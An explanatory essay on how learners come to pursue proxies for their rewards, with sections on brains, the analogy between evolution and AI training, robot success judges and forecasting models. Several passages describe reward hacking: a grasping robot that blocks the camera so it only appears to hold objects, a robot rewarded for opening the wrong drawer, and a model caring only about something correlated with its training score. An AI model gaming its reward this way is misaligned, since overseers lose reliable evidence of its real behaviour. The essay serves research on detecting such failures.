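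Some goals do not look like set points. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes agents that choose their own goals, favouring those where they expect to do better than their current estimate. Once such an agent can reliably reach the end of a maze, the maze stops attracting it and it moves on to another goal. If the agent decided that everything was rewarding, Gershman argues, nothing would be better than expected, so the attraction would disappear. He adds that an animal that enjoyed something dangerous, such as falling off cliffs, would not live long.

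Care for others is harder to trace to one's own body. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes simulated agents that are rewarded for returning towards their set points. Some of these agents can also observe a partner's internal state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes similar simulations, in which both agents had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not care for the partner, but care appeared when the partner's condition also affected the agent's own. The programmers could connect the two bodies directly, whereas a real animal would need some part of its brain to recognise that another animal is suffering and turn that into a feeling.

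### Concepts that genes cannot locate

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly connect a learned concept, such as death, to a feeling, such as fear. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, probably begins life with largely random connections and learns its concepts from experience, so different people may represent death with quite different cells. The genome is fixed at conception, before these cells exist, and their location will vary, so it can't specify a circuit that runs from them to fear. An engineer who wanted to reward an AI for thinking about trees would have the same problem, because before training there is no way to write code that finds the tree concept in the finished network.

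Sensory inputs are different because their nerve cells develop in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to the cells leading from the eye and have it trigger reward. He doubts that genes could do the same for being cheated, seeking power or thinking about one's family. If he is right, attitudes to these things would have to develop from simpler rewards and learning. His estimate of the chance that genes can directly access several interesting mental events varied between 3% and 8% as he talked to other researchers and read more.

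The brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions quite differently from those of sighted people. A circuit wired to the place where a sighted brain usually represents the concept of a person would miss it in theirs, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. This is strong evidence against circuits that rely on fixed locations, but much weaker evidence against circuits that find a concept some other way.

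Commenters on Turner's essay proposed several such routes. One pointed out that bodies had elaborate control systems long before they had a cortex. As the cortex developed, it learned to predict signals from those older systems, which would automatically tie its concepts to them. The sight of a stranger with a weapon triggers the body's older fear chemistry because the cortex has learned what tends to follow. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

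Another commenter suggested that genes could specify a concept with examples. If they somehow stored ten compressed pictures of trees, a mature brain could search for the cells that responded most to all ten. Death could be whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to act. Turner replied that "unable to act" is just as hard to locate as "death". Quintin Pope, who worked with him on these ideas, added that children often have to learn that death is bad. People could come to fear it by noticing that it would take away everything else they value.

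Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "directly". To avoid the word, one commenter proposed looking for a gene whose only visible effect is to change how people think about, say, seeking power. Such a gene would show fine control over a concept, whatever the mechanism, but proving that it had no other effects would be hard.

### Training a detector with an innate signal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts that learned concepts have no predictable location and proposes a way around this problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that genes specify in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genetically specified part contains crude detectors, such as one that responds to small skittering shapes.

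Suppose that detector fires and makes a person jump. At that moment, a separate group of cells receives both the detector's signal, which serves as the correct answer, and the current activity of the cortex, which includes the concept of a spider among millions of other signals. The group adjusts its connections until it can predict the detector's response from cortical activity alone. Because it finds the relevant cortical cells by correlation, the genes need to specify only where the group's output goes, which is the same in everyone, and not where those cells are. Afterwards, the words "there's a spider behind you" are enough to cause alarm.

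The group could easily learn the wrong thing. If a person is daydreaming about a holiday when a spider appears, it might connect holidays with alarm. Byrnes suggests that a reflex prevents this by pulling attention to the spider, and that the group learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the scheme to goslings, which follow the first suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. During this period, a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a group of cells on whatever the gosling is looking at. Training then stops permanently, and the gosling follows whatever the cells have learned to recognize, which is usually its mother but can be a boot or a box. When an earlier commenter cited imprinting, Turner replied that it starts from things the senses can detect, which his argument allows.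 Byrnes's scheme also starts from the senses, and it shows how much an animal can learn from them.

Byrnes calls this part of his account "rock-solid", though he claims only that it is plausible for goslings. He is less sure about how people respond to others' feelings. He thinks that seeing someone punched in the stomach activates some of the same cortical patterns as being punched, which briefly sends a weak cringe signal to the brainstem. Innate circuits could turn that signal into compassion or, towards an enemy, pleasure.

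If the account is right, people can care about things they cannot sense, provided that some crude signal reliably accompanied those things. A baby's face and cry can train the concept of "my child", which then covers a grown son on another continent, or an adopted child who is not closely related to the parent. No detector responds to the number of a person's descendants, so nothing trains a desire to increase it.

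Designers could use the same method for the percentages tutor. They could give the phone bill test to a few hundred pupils and train a program to predict the results from records of the lessons. A tutor rewarded by that program would be following a learned stand-in, like the gosling, and could still hack its reward.

### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

Selection on fitness resembles training on a score, and some AI safety researchers treat the human case as a warning. Over many generations, selection favoured the spread of genes, yet it produced people who mostly pursue other things. Even people who understand genetics rarely try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. This mismatch did little harm to fitness while conditions stayed roughly the same, but it grew when people became clever enough to invent contraception. An AI could similarly score well in training while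 caring about something that merely correlated with the score, and the difference might appear only in new conditions or when the AI became more capable.

Genetic change is slow, but the brains it produced learned quickly and built civilisations in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. The "sharp left turn" is the warning that AI training will likewise create some inner process that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, leaving no time to correct its goals.

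Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI training. He argues that each generation of animals learns a great deal, but this learning is lost when the animals die, and selection only slightly shifts which traits are common. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, far more learning accumulated and abilities jumped. AI training doesn't lose learning in this way, because each update makes lasting changes to the network. Pope argues that to recreate the human case, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, leave human values out of the second learner's objective, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process and let it run unsupervised.

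Pope and Turner think training is better compared to learning within one lifetime. The genome corresponds to what engineers write down before training, including the network's design and the reward function, and the brain's learning corresponds to training. On this view, people are an example of simple rewards producing broad and fairly stable values, such as love of family and dogs, without direct access to those concepts.

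*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's history. Animals have long passed on more than genes, for example by teaching their young or, in the case of beavers, leaving them a dam, so culture probably did not suddenly release a stored-up advantage, as Pope describes. Other critics say that he sets too high a standard, since few historical comparisons would hold up if the mechanisms had to be identical. Models that reason at length before answering also reintroduce something like a fast process inside a slow one, although engineers train that reasoning too.

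A different objection is that selection did fairly well. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, notes that people reliably learn what counts as high status and pursue it, though status is an abstract idea. Byrnes's account suggests how this could happen without genes that contain the concept. But selection favored pursuing status because it led to reproduction, and it probably does so much less now. It is also easy to name something a finished creature cares about, but a developer has to choose the goal beforehand.

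The human case shows that selecting for an outcome need not produce a learner that wants that outcome. One clear example is enough to establish this, even though evolution had no intentions. The example is much weaker evidence of how likely or how large the mismatch will be in a trained network, because the mechanisms differ. Ancestral animals had neither a signal for fitness nor any concept of it, whereas a language model has usually read about its developers' aims before reinforcement learning begins, so it could come to pursue those aims or the reward itself.

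The comparison with learning in a single lifetime is not entirely reassuring either. The human brain's reward system reinforces eating when hungry, yet people fast for religious reasons, and most would refuse a device that stimulated their reward system directly. Their goals depend on their rewards and on everything they have learned, including what they think of the rewards. Finding out what a particular trained model pursues requires evidence from that model, such as tests of whether it seeks reward when doing so conflicts with its developers' wishes.

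## Robots: judging whether a physical task succeeded

A robot's task is usually over within minutes, so its designers, unlike evolution, rarely need a substitute for a result that comes much later. Anyone nearby can see whether a shirt is folded. The difficulty is that a robot learning by practice makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and someone or something must judge each one before the robot can learn from it.

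In RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, people judge whether the robot succeeded. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and a revised version appeared under the same title in the proceedings of the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026). The paper is named after the model trained with RECAP, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a program that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for the robot's arms.

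### Demonstrations, practice and corrections

Most models of this kind learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to copy the movements. The robot then succeeds some of the time, but it makes small mistakes, such as gripping an object off-centre. Each mistake leaves it in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, where a bigger mistake is more likely. To become reliable, the robot needs training on the situations its own mistakes create.

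RECAP first pre-trains a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and many kinds of robot. It then trains the model further on demonstrations of a single task, such as making espresso, until the model can attempt that task on its own.

Next, the robot practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who takes over the controls when something goes wrong, which shows the model how to recover. The researchers add all the attempts to their data, retrain the model, and repeat the cycle if needed, though one round is often enough for a large improvement. They restart from the pre-trained model each time because they found that this kept the model from drifting over several rounds.

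RECAP treats everything the expert does during a correction as good. Amin and colleagues accept that this isn't quite true, since taking over disrupts the task and experts also make mistakes. Corrections are best at fixing large errors but do little for speed. To get faster, the robot has to learn from its own better and worse attempts.

### How a failed insertion counts against the grasp

Human raters judge each attempt against several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and the researchers combine these judgments into one label, success or failure. For espresso, the robot must grind and tamp the coffee, lock it into the machine, extract the shot and serve it within 200 seconds, without a serious mistake such as a spill, so the label doesn't reflect how the coffee tastes.

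The label then determines the reward. If an attempt ends at step T, the reward at step t is

r = 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded

r = −C if t = T and the attempt failed

r = −1 at every earlier step

Here C is a large constant. A success that takes 5,000 steps earns about −5,000, a faster success earns more, and a failure earns far less than either. People only judge whether each attempt succeeded, and a clock measures how long it took.

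That one bit arrives at the end, so RECAP needs a way to work out which earlier actions led to the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, illustrates the problem with a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee and locks into the espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at the wrong angle, the mistake shows only when the robot tries to insert it, several actions later.

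RECAP's solution is a value function, in this case a second and smaller model that works from the camera images. For an attempt that is going well, its prediction is minus the number of steps left. The researchers train it on all the labelled attempts so far, then use it to calculate the *advantage* of each action:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps from now) − V(now)

V is the value function's prediction, and 50 steps take about a second. A positive advantage means things went better over that second than the value function predicted.

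Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10,000 and every attempt lasts another 5,000 steps after the grasp. A success is then worth −5,000 from that point and a failure −15,000. With a straight grip, 90% of attempts succeed, so the average is −6,000. With a crooked grip, only 10% succeed, and the average is −14,000. If the robot gets a straight grip 80% of the time and the grasp itself takes 50 steps, the value just before the grasp is

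0.8 × (−6,000) + 0.2 × (−14,000) − 50 = −7,650

A crooked grasp therefore has an advantage of −50 − 14,000 + 7,650 = −6,400, and a straight one has an advantage of +1,600. If the crooked attempt then fails at the machine, the final result is only 1,000 worse than the value function predicted after the grasp. The grasp gets 6,400 points of blame, and the robot's later actions together get the other 1,000. This works only if the data contain enough crooked grasps for the value function to learn what usually follows them.

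The last step is to change the policy. During training, RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, depending on whether the action's advantage passes a threshold. The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own practice counts as positive. The model learns to produce both kinds of action, and when the robot goes to work, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". Poor attempts stay in the training data, so the model also learns what to avoid.

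### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and the *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The fairest comparison is with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice. On the espresso task and a laundry task with 11 types of item, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except this laundry task, which the researchers scored on one of its hardest items, a button-up shirt.

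The robot's success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts was already near its maximum before practice. Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no corrections, mostly made the robot faster, raising throughput by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder, and each round included 600 unaided and 360 corrected attempts. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

The researchers also tried two other training methods on the T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression copies good actions and largely ignores bad ones, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both fell far short of RECAP, even though RECAP had helped collect the data. RECAP did worse when trained on only the demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's unaided attempts, so the robot's own practice added something that the experts' data didn't.

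In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Both versions of the paper attribute this to unaided practice alone. But an appendix to the 2025 version lists more than 600 corrected attempts for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from unaided practice.

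In the best-known result, the robot made espresso for 13 hours, according to both versions of the paper. According to the company's announcement, it ran from 5:30am to 11:30pm, which would be 18 hours. The robot also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but the failure rates come from separate, timed trials.

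The trials leave a lot untested. The researchers collected practice data and tested the model in the same setting, so the results don't show how well it would work with a different espresso machine. They trained a separate specialist for each task. Human raters judged both the practice and the tests, so a fault they tend to overlook could persist through training without lowering the reported success rate.

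The method still needs people to label attempts, take over from the robot and reset the scene, and it retrains only after a whole batch of attempts. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) instead studies learning during practice, for steps such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

### Replacing the human judge

People can reliably judge whether most household tasks succeeded, but their time is expensive. By the formula used earlier for the percentages tutor, telling a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes about 680 attempts with each version of a robot's policy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to distinguish the policies with confidence.

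One replacement is a *success classifier*, a model that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot has finished its task. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module, because success looks different in each. Each classifier takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the reward is 1 when its score passes 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A person no longer has to judge each attempt, but someone has to build a new classifier for every new task.

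Another replacement is a reward for visible progress, which gives the robot feedback before it finishes the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to score progress on many tasks, using more than a million recordings of robots and people. It labels the halfway frame of an expert's recording as 50% complete. Failed attempts can't be scored this simply, so the model also learns to pick which of two recordings better carries out an instruction. Some recordings are played backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost.

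Liang and colleagues then let a real robot arm practise with Robometer's scores as its reward. Robometer also detected when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to put the objects back. In 45 minutes or less, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, a rival reward model, it reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum score to attempts that picked up the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap is six successes, which is fairly weak evidence by itself. The gap was wider on a longer, two-stage task, where the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

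Progress rewards can also follow the stages of a procedure. *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extracts key moments from demonstrations, such as drawing up liquid and lifting the pipette. The robot earns a growing reward as its camera images match each moment in turn. After 40 to 60 minutes of practice, it had an average success rate of 82% on four laboratory tasks, compared with 47% for the best alternative, which gave a reward only at the end. The alternative did better at fitting a pipette tip, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 80%. People still took over during practice when the robot went wrong.

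### The wrong drawer

Robometer had a fault similar to the one Liang and colleagues found in RoboReward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. With training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer more often. When Luo and colleagues instead based the reward on the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, success rose and wrong-drawer failures stayed roughly level. They then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

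| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether the reward model scores successes above failures. It did so in 85% of randomly chosen pairs, mainly because most failures were attempts that got nowhere and scored badly. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely above chance. The second check is whether the success rate rises during training, and it did.

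The explanation is that training increases whatever scores above average, not only what scores highest. When training penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, the best achievable policy gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

(old probability) × e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If every attempt earned the average for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to about 23%. This is a simplified calculation, but it comes close to what happened in the simulation.

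Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that designers can run before training. They let the starting policy make between 120 and 512 attempts, label the results, and check whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they would replace. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. It needs far fewer labels than a single training run, which has 5,040 attempts. However, designers can only test for types of failure they have already thought of.

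They also found a correction, shown in the last row of the table. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored those. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked like one that had opened nothing. The correction needs no labels, but it needs a simulator, because nobody can produce the second set of images in a real kitchen.

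### What the camera cannot see

Human judges can make this kind of mistake too. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

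That experiment is old, but contact is still hard to detect. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models as judges of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. They scored each model by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, though it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better.

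A judge with an accuracy of 0.77 is a poor source of reward while the robot is still bad at the task. If the judge correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge would approve about 15 successes and 18 failures. More than half of the rewarded attempts would then be failures. Random errors would mostly slow learning. Rewarding the robot for the wrong drawer is worse because the same error recurs and training reinforces it.

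The models did well when an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded, and badly when success depended on contact. On one collection of assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. In a view of the whole workspace, a fully inserted peg may differ from a partly inserted one by only a few dozen pixels. The models tended to assume success when the images were ambiguous, although the evidence for this comes mainly from the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4.

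Training models specifically to detect robot failures didn't help much. All five such models scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a more accurate detector, with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of a robot model it had trained on. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the general-purpose model it was built from. A team that trains a detector on its own robot could get good results, but it would have to test the detector again after changing the robot or the camera.

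In Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, cropping the images to the relevant part raised the best model's average by 2.3 points, but its score on the assembly tasks rose only to 0.59. Touch may be more useful for assembly. Four of the 14 collections include recordings of force or sound, which could show that a peg is fully inserted even when the images can't, but the researchers gave the models only the images and the instruction.

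## Forecasting: letting events grade the prediction

Judging a forecast is often easier than judging a robot's work, because newspapers and official records report whether the event happened. A program that forecasts elections, court rulings or interest rates can therefore learn from the outcomes. But outcomes arrive late, and one outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a single forecast, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten.

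Developers avoid most of the delay by training the model on events that are already over but whose outcomes were not in its earlier training data. They deal with luck by averaging over thousands of events and using a scoring formula that gives honest probabilities the best score on average.

### Turning past events into questions

Suppose a language model's training text ends in July 2025, so the model has seen no news from 2026. In December 2026, a developer can set a cutoff date of 1 March 2026, show the model only news published by then, and ask whether the central bank will cut interest rates by 1 May. The model reasons through the evidence and gives a probability. The developer already knows what the bank did, so they can score the forecast immediately.

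*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure. Software writes yes-or-no questions from the news before each cutoff, and a separate language model, the *resolver*, then determines each outcome from later news. The resolver has no access to the forecasts, and the forecaster has no access to the later news. The training questions have cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, and the test questions from February 2025 onwards. The training and test periods are not completely separate, because events resolve days or weeks after the cutoff, so the results of the last training questions can date from after the test period began.

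The order of questions matters within training too. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed their model each question once, in date order. When a model went over the questions again, it had in effect already learned the outcomes, and it overfitted severely. Their largest run covered 110,000 questions in about three days on a single eight-processor machine, whereas waiting for that many new events would have taken years.

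### Why honest probabilities score best

The most common score is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is (p − y)², and the learner's reward is minus the loss.

Suppose the event's true chance, given everything the forecaster knows, is q. The forecaster loses (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

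q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast p appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the forecast equals the true chance, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. The table shows the expected loss when the true chance is 0.7, both for the Brier score and for a rule that is not proper, the absolute difference between p and y.

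| Forecast | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it doesn't | Expected Brier loss | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a forecast is scored by its absolute distance from the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability gets the best expected score by forecasting 1. A learner trained on this score would drift toward forecasts of 0 and 1.

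The remaining 0.21 comes from chance, and only better information can lower it. Suppose an article would show whether the chance is really 0.9 or 0.5, and each is true in half of such cases. A forecaster who reads it has an expected loss of (0.09 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.17. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, in general, a forecaster's shortfall is the sum of an *information gap*, from evidence it failed to find, and a *reporting gap*, from stating probabilities that don't match the evidence it has. The same score can therefore train a forecaster both to find evidence and to judge it.

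Some studies instead use the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes errors much more heavily. A forecast of 0.999 for something that doesn't happen loses 6.9 points, while the Brier loss for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best average score, but not the best chance of coming first in a contest, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose forecasters in 2023 are answering questions about American politics in 2025, and the presidential election is a toss-up. A forecaster who picks a winner and bases every other answer on that pick will score very well half the time and very badly the other half. An honest forecaster will almost never come first. Training on the average score avoids this problem,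 but a developer who trains twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best on a single period's questions may be choosing one that gambled and got lucky.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

If a likely event fails to happen, every sensible forecast of it scores badly. Learning from the raw score would discourage good reasoning along with bad. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by having the model attempt each question several times, typically four or eight, with the same information. Training then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the better attempts more likely. The group average replaces the value function that developers would have to train in other methods.

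Suppose the true chance is 0.7, and half the attempts in a group say 0.7 while the other half say 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the attempts that said 0.9 finish 0.04 above the group's average. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and those attempts finish 0.16 below it. On average they get

0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02

so training makes the overconfident answer less likely, as it should.

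The standard version of GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. This keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, so the attempts that said 0.9 get +1 or −1 respectively. Their average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes them *more* likely. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalizing a confident mistake far more than it rewards a confident success, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty and the reward equal in size.

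Ye and colleagues worked out what the learner ends up aiming for in large groups. Each outcome's true chance is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example this gives

(0.7 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.04 + 0.3 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 0.90

Once the attempts have moved up to 0.9 and 0.95, the same formula gives about 0.97, so the target keeps moving away from 0.7 as the learner trains toward it. The extra step does much less harm in mathematics, because a problem has one right answer and there is no second outcome whose probability could be distorted.

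Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on a minimal learner. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a yes, and let the learner forecast any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. With division, it learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a chance below a half and 0.99 for every category above. A forecaster is well *calibrated* when events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The average gap between forecast and actual frequencies was 0.239 with division and 0.002 without it. A language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments had the same fault, with a gap of 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it.

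A developer could easily miss the fault, because it didn't change how often the model picked the likelier side. In the first experiment, the model did so 75% of the time with or without division. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern with real news events that had several possible results. The probabilities got steadily worse during training, while the top choice stayed about as accurate.

### Three training runs

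Turtel, Franklin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability. The model saw news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer, the model reasoned that its estimate was right unless it was missing something, then gave a probability of 1. Without GRPO's division step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the developers had to add penalties for these failures.

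The best system trained on another 100,000 automatically written questions and combined the answers from seven runs. It used ReMax, a related method that also subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Part of the gain over the untrained model comes from combining seven answers.

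The system's forecasts were less accurate than the market's on average, but betting on them would have made money. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the system's forecast, and paying a cent extra for costs. The profit was $52 on $433 spent. Almost all of it came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the system's bets won about 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

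*Future-as-Label* used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the logarithmic score, four attempts per question and no division. After the model trained on 5,120 questions, its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model of the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. On 500 test questions generated automatically in the same way as the training set, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

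Mantic, a British forecasting company, described its method in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Research agents gather evidence on each question. The model then uses special tools to describe when the event is likely to happen, as a mixture of scenarios, which gives the probability that it happens before the deadline. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. It used the Brier score because the logarithmic score made training less stable.

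Mantic reports results on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on unseen Metaculus questions, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. The trained model also made different mistakes from the commercial models, so combining its forecasts with theirs was useful. In the best mixture of five forecasts, two came from the trained model.

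### How rarely things happen

Most questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" resolve no, because most things people ask about don't happen in any given month. A model could improve a lot by learning only that. If 20% of questions resolve yes, answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, and answering 20% every time gives 0.16.

Mantic reports that 18.8% of the equivalent questions in the previous tournament resolved yes. Forecasting 18.8% for every question in its test would have scored 22.3. The untrained model scored 38.6, so it was already doing far more than predicting the average rate. Training might still have taught it to lower all its forecasts a little, but without the research and special tools, the model gained only 3 points from training instead of 7. A model doesn't need research to learn that most things don't happen, so most of the gain probably came from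 better use of the evidence and the tools.

The large improvement in *Future-as-Label* is harder to interpret. The untrained model's 0.247 on the Metaculus questions is almost what it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Turtel and colleagues compare the trained model with larger models and with repeated sampling, but not with a constant forecast. A constant forecast would match the trained model's 0.179 if about 23% of the questions resolved yes, and Mantic's figures imply almost the same rate for a Metaculus tournament in the spring of 2025. The two sets of questions are different, so this doesn't show that the model learned only the base rate, but the published comparison doesn't rule that out.

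The simulated bets in the 2025 study are better evidence of real skill. A market price should already reflect how rarely such events happen, so a model that knew only that would make little profit by betting.

Ye and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect directly. They gave several models the same articles and compared their forecasts, which ruled out differences in searching. Their questions have several possible answers, so they add up the squared errors over all of them, giving scores from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Training improved the model's score by about 0.06 with articles and by 0.035 without them, so more than half of the improvement with articles came from a better default answer. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the roughly 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. It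 had mostly learned not to make confident forecasts without evidence, which is useful but far from an ability to predict events.

### Searching an archive instead of the web

In most of these experiments, the model learned only to interpret evidence that someone else had gathered. If the summary left out a crucial article, training could not make up for the omission. Giving the model a live search engine wouldn't work either, since it would find the outcome it was supposed to predict.

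*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an archive of 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026 and 1,568 finished Polymarket events. A model forecasts each event on three to ten simulated dates before the result. On each date it can search the archive, open articles and run code, but the search returns only articles dated on or before that day. An article's date is its publication date or, if that is missing, the time a web crawler collected it. Because the archive never changes, developers can replay the same day for any number of models. All twelve models tested forecast better with the research tools than without them.

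To avoid trivial questions, the developers removed events for which market prices already implied near certainty in the result that occurred. Because this filter depends on knowing the result, it removes events where a near-certain forecast was right but can keep those where it was wrong. Models trained on the remaining events could learn to expect surprises slightly more often than they occur.

AlphaBet is a training method that uses this archive. Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released before any of the events took place. They had the model forecast 1,028 events, each from several dates, and scored every forecast against the final result. Its Brier score on later events (lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was much stronger than GLM-4.5-Air before the training. Training with only one date per event lowered the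 score to 0.668. The extra dates improved forecasts at every distance from the result, especially those made more than two weeks ahead.

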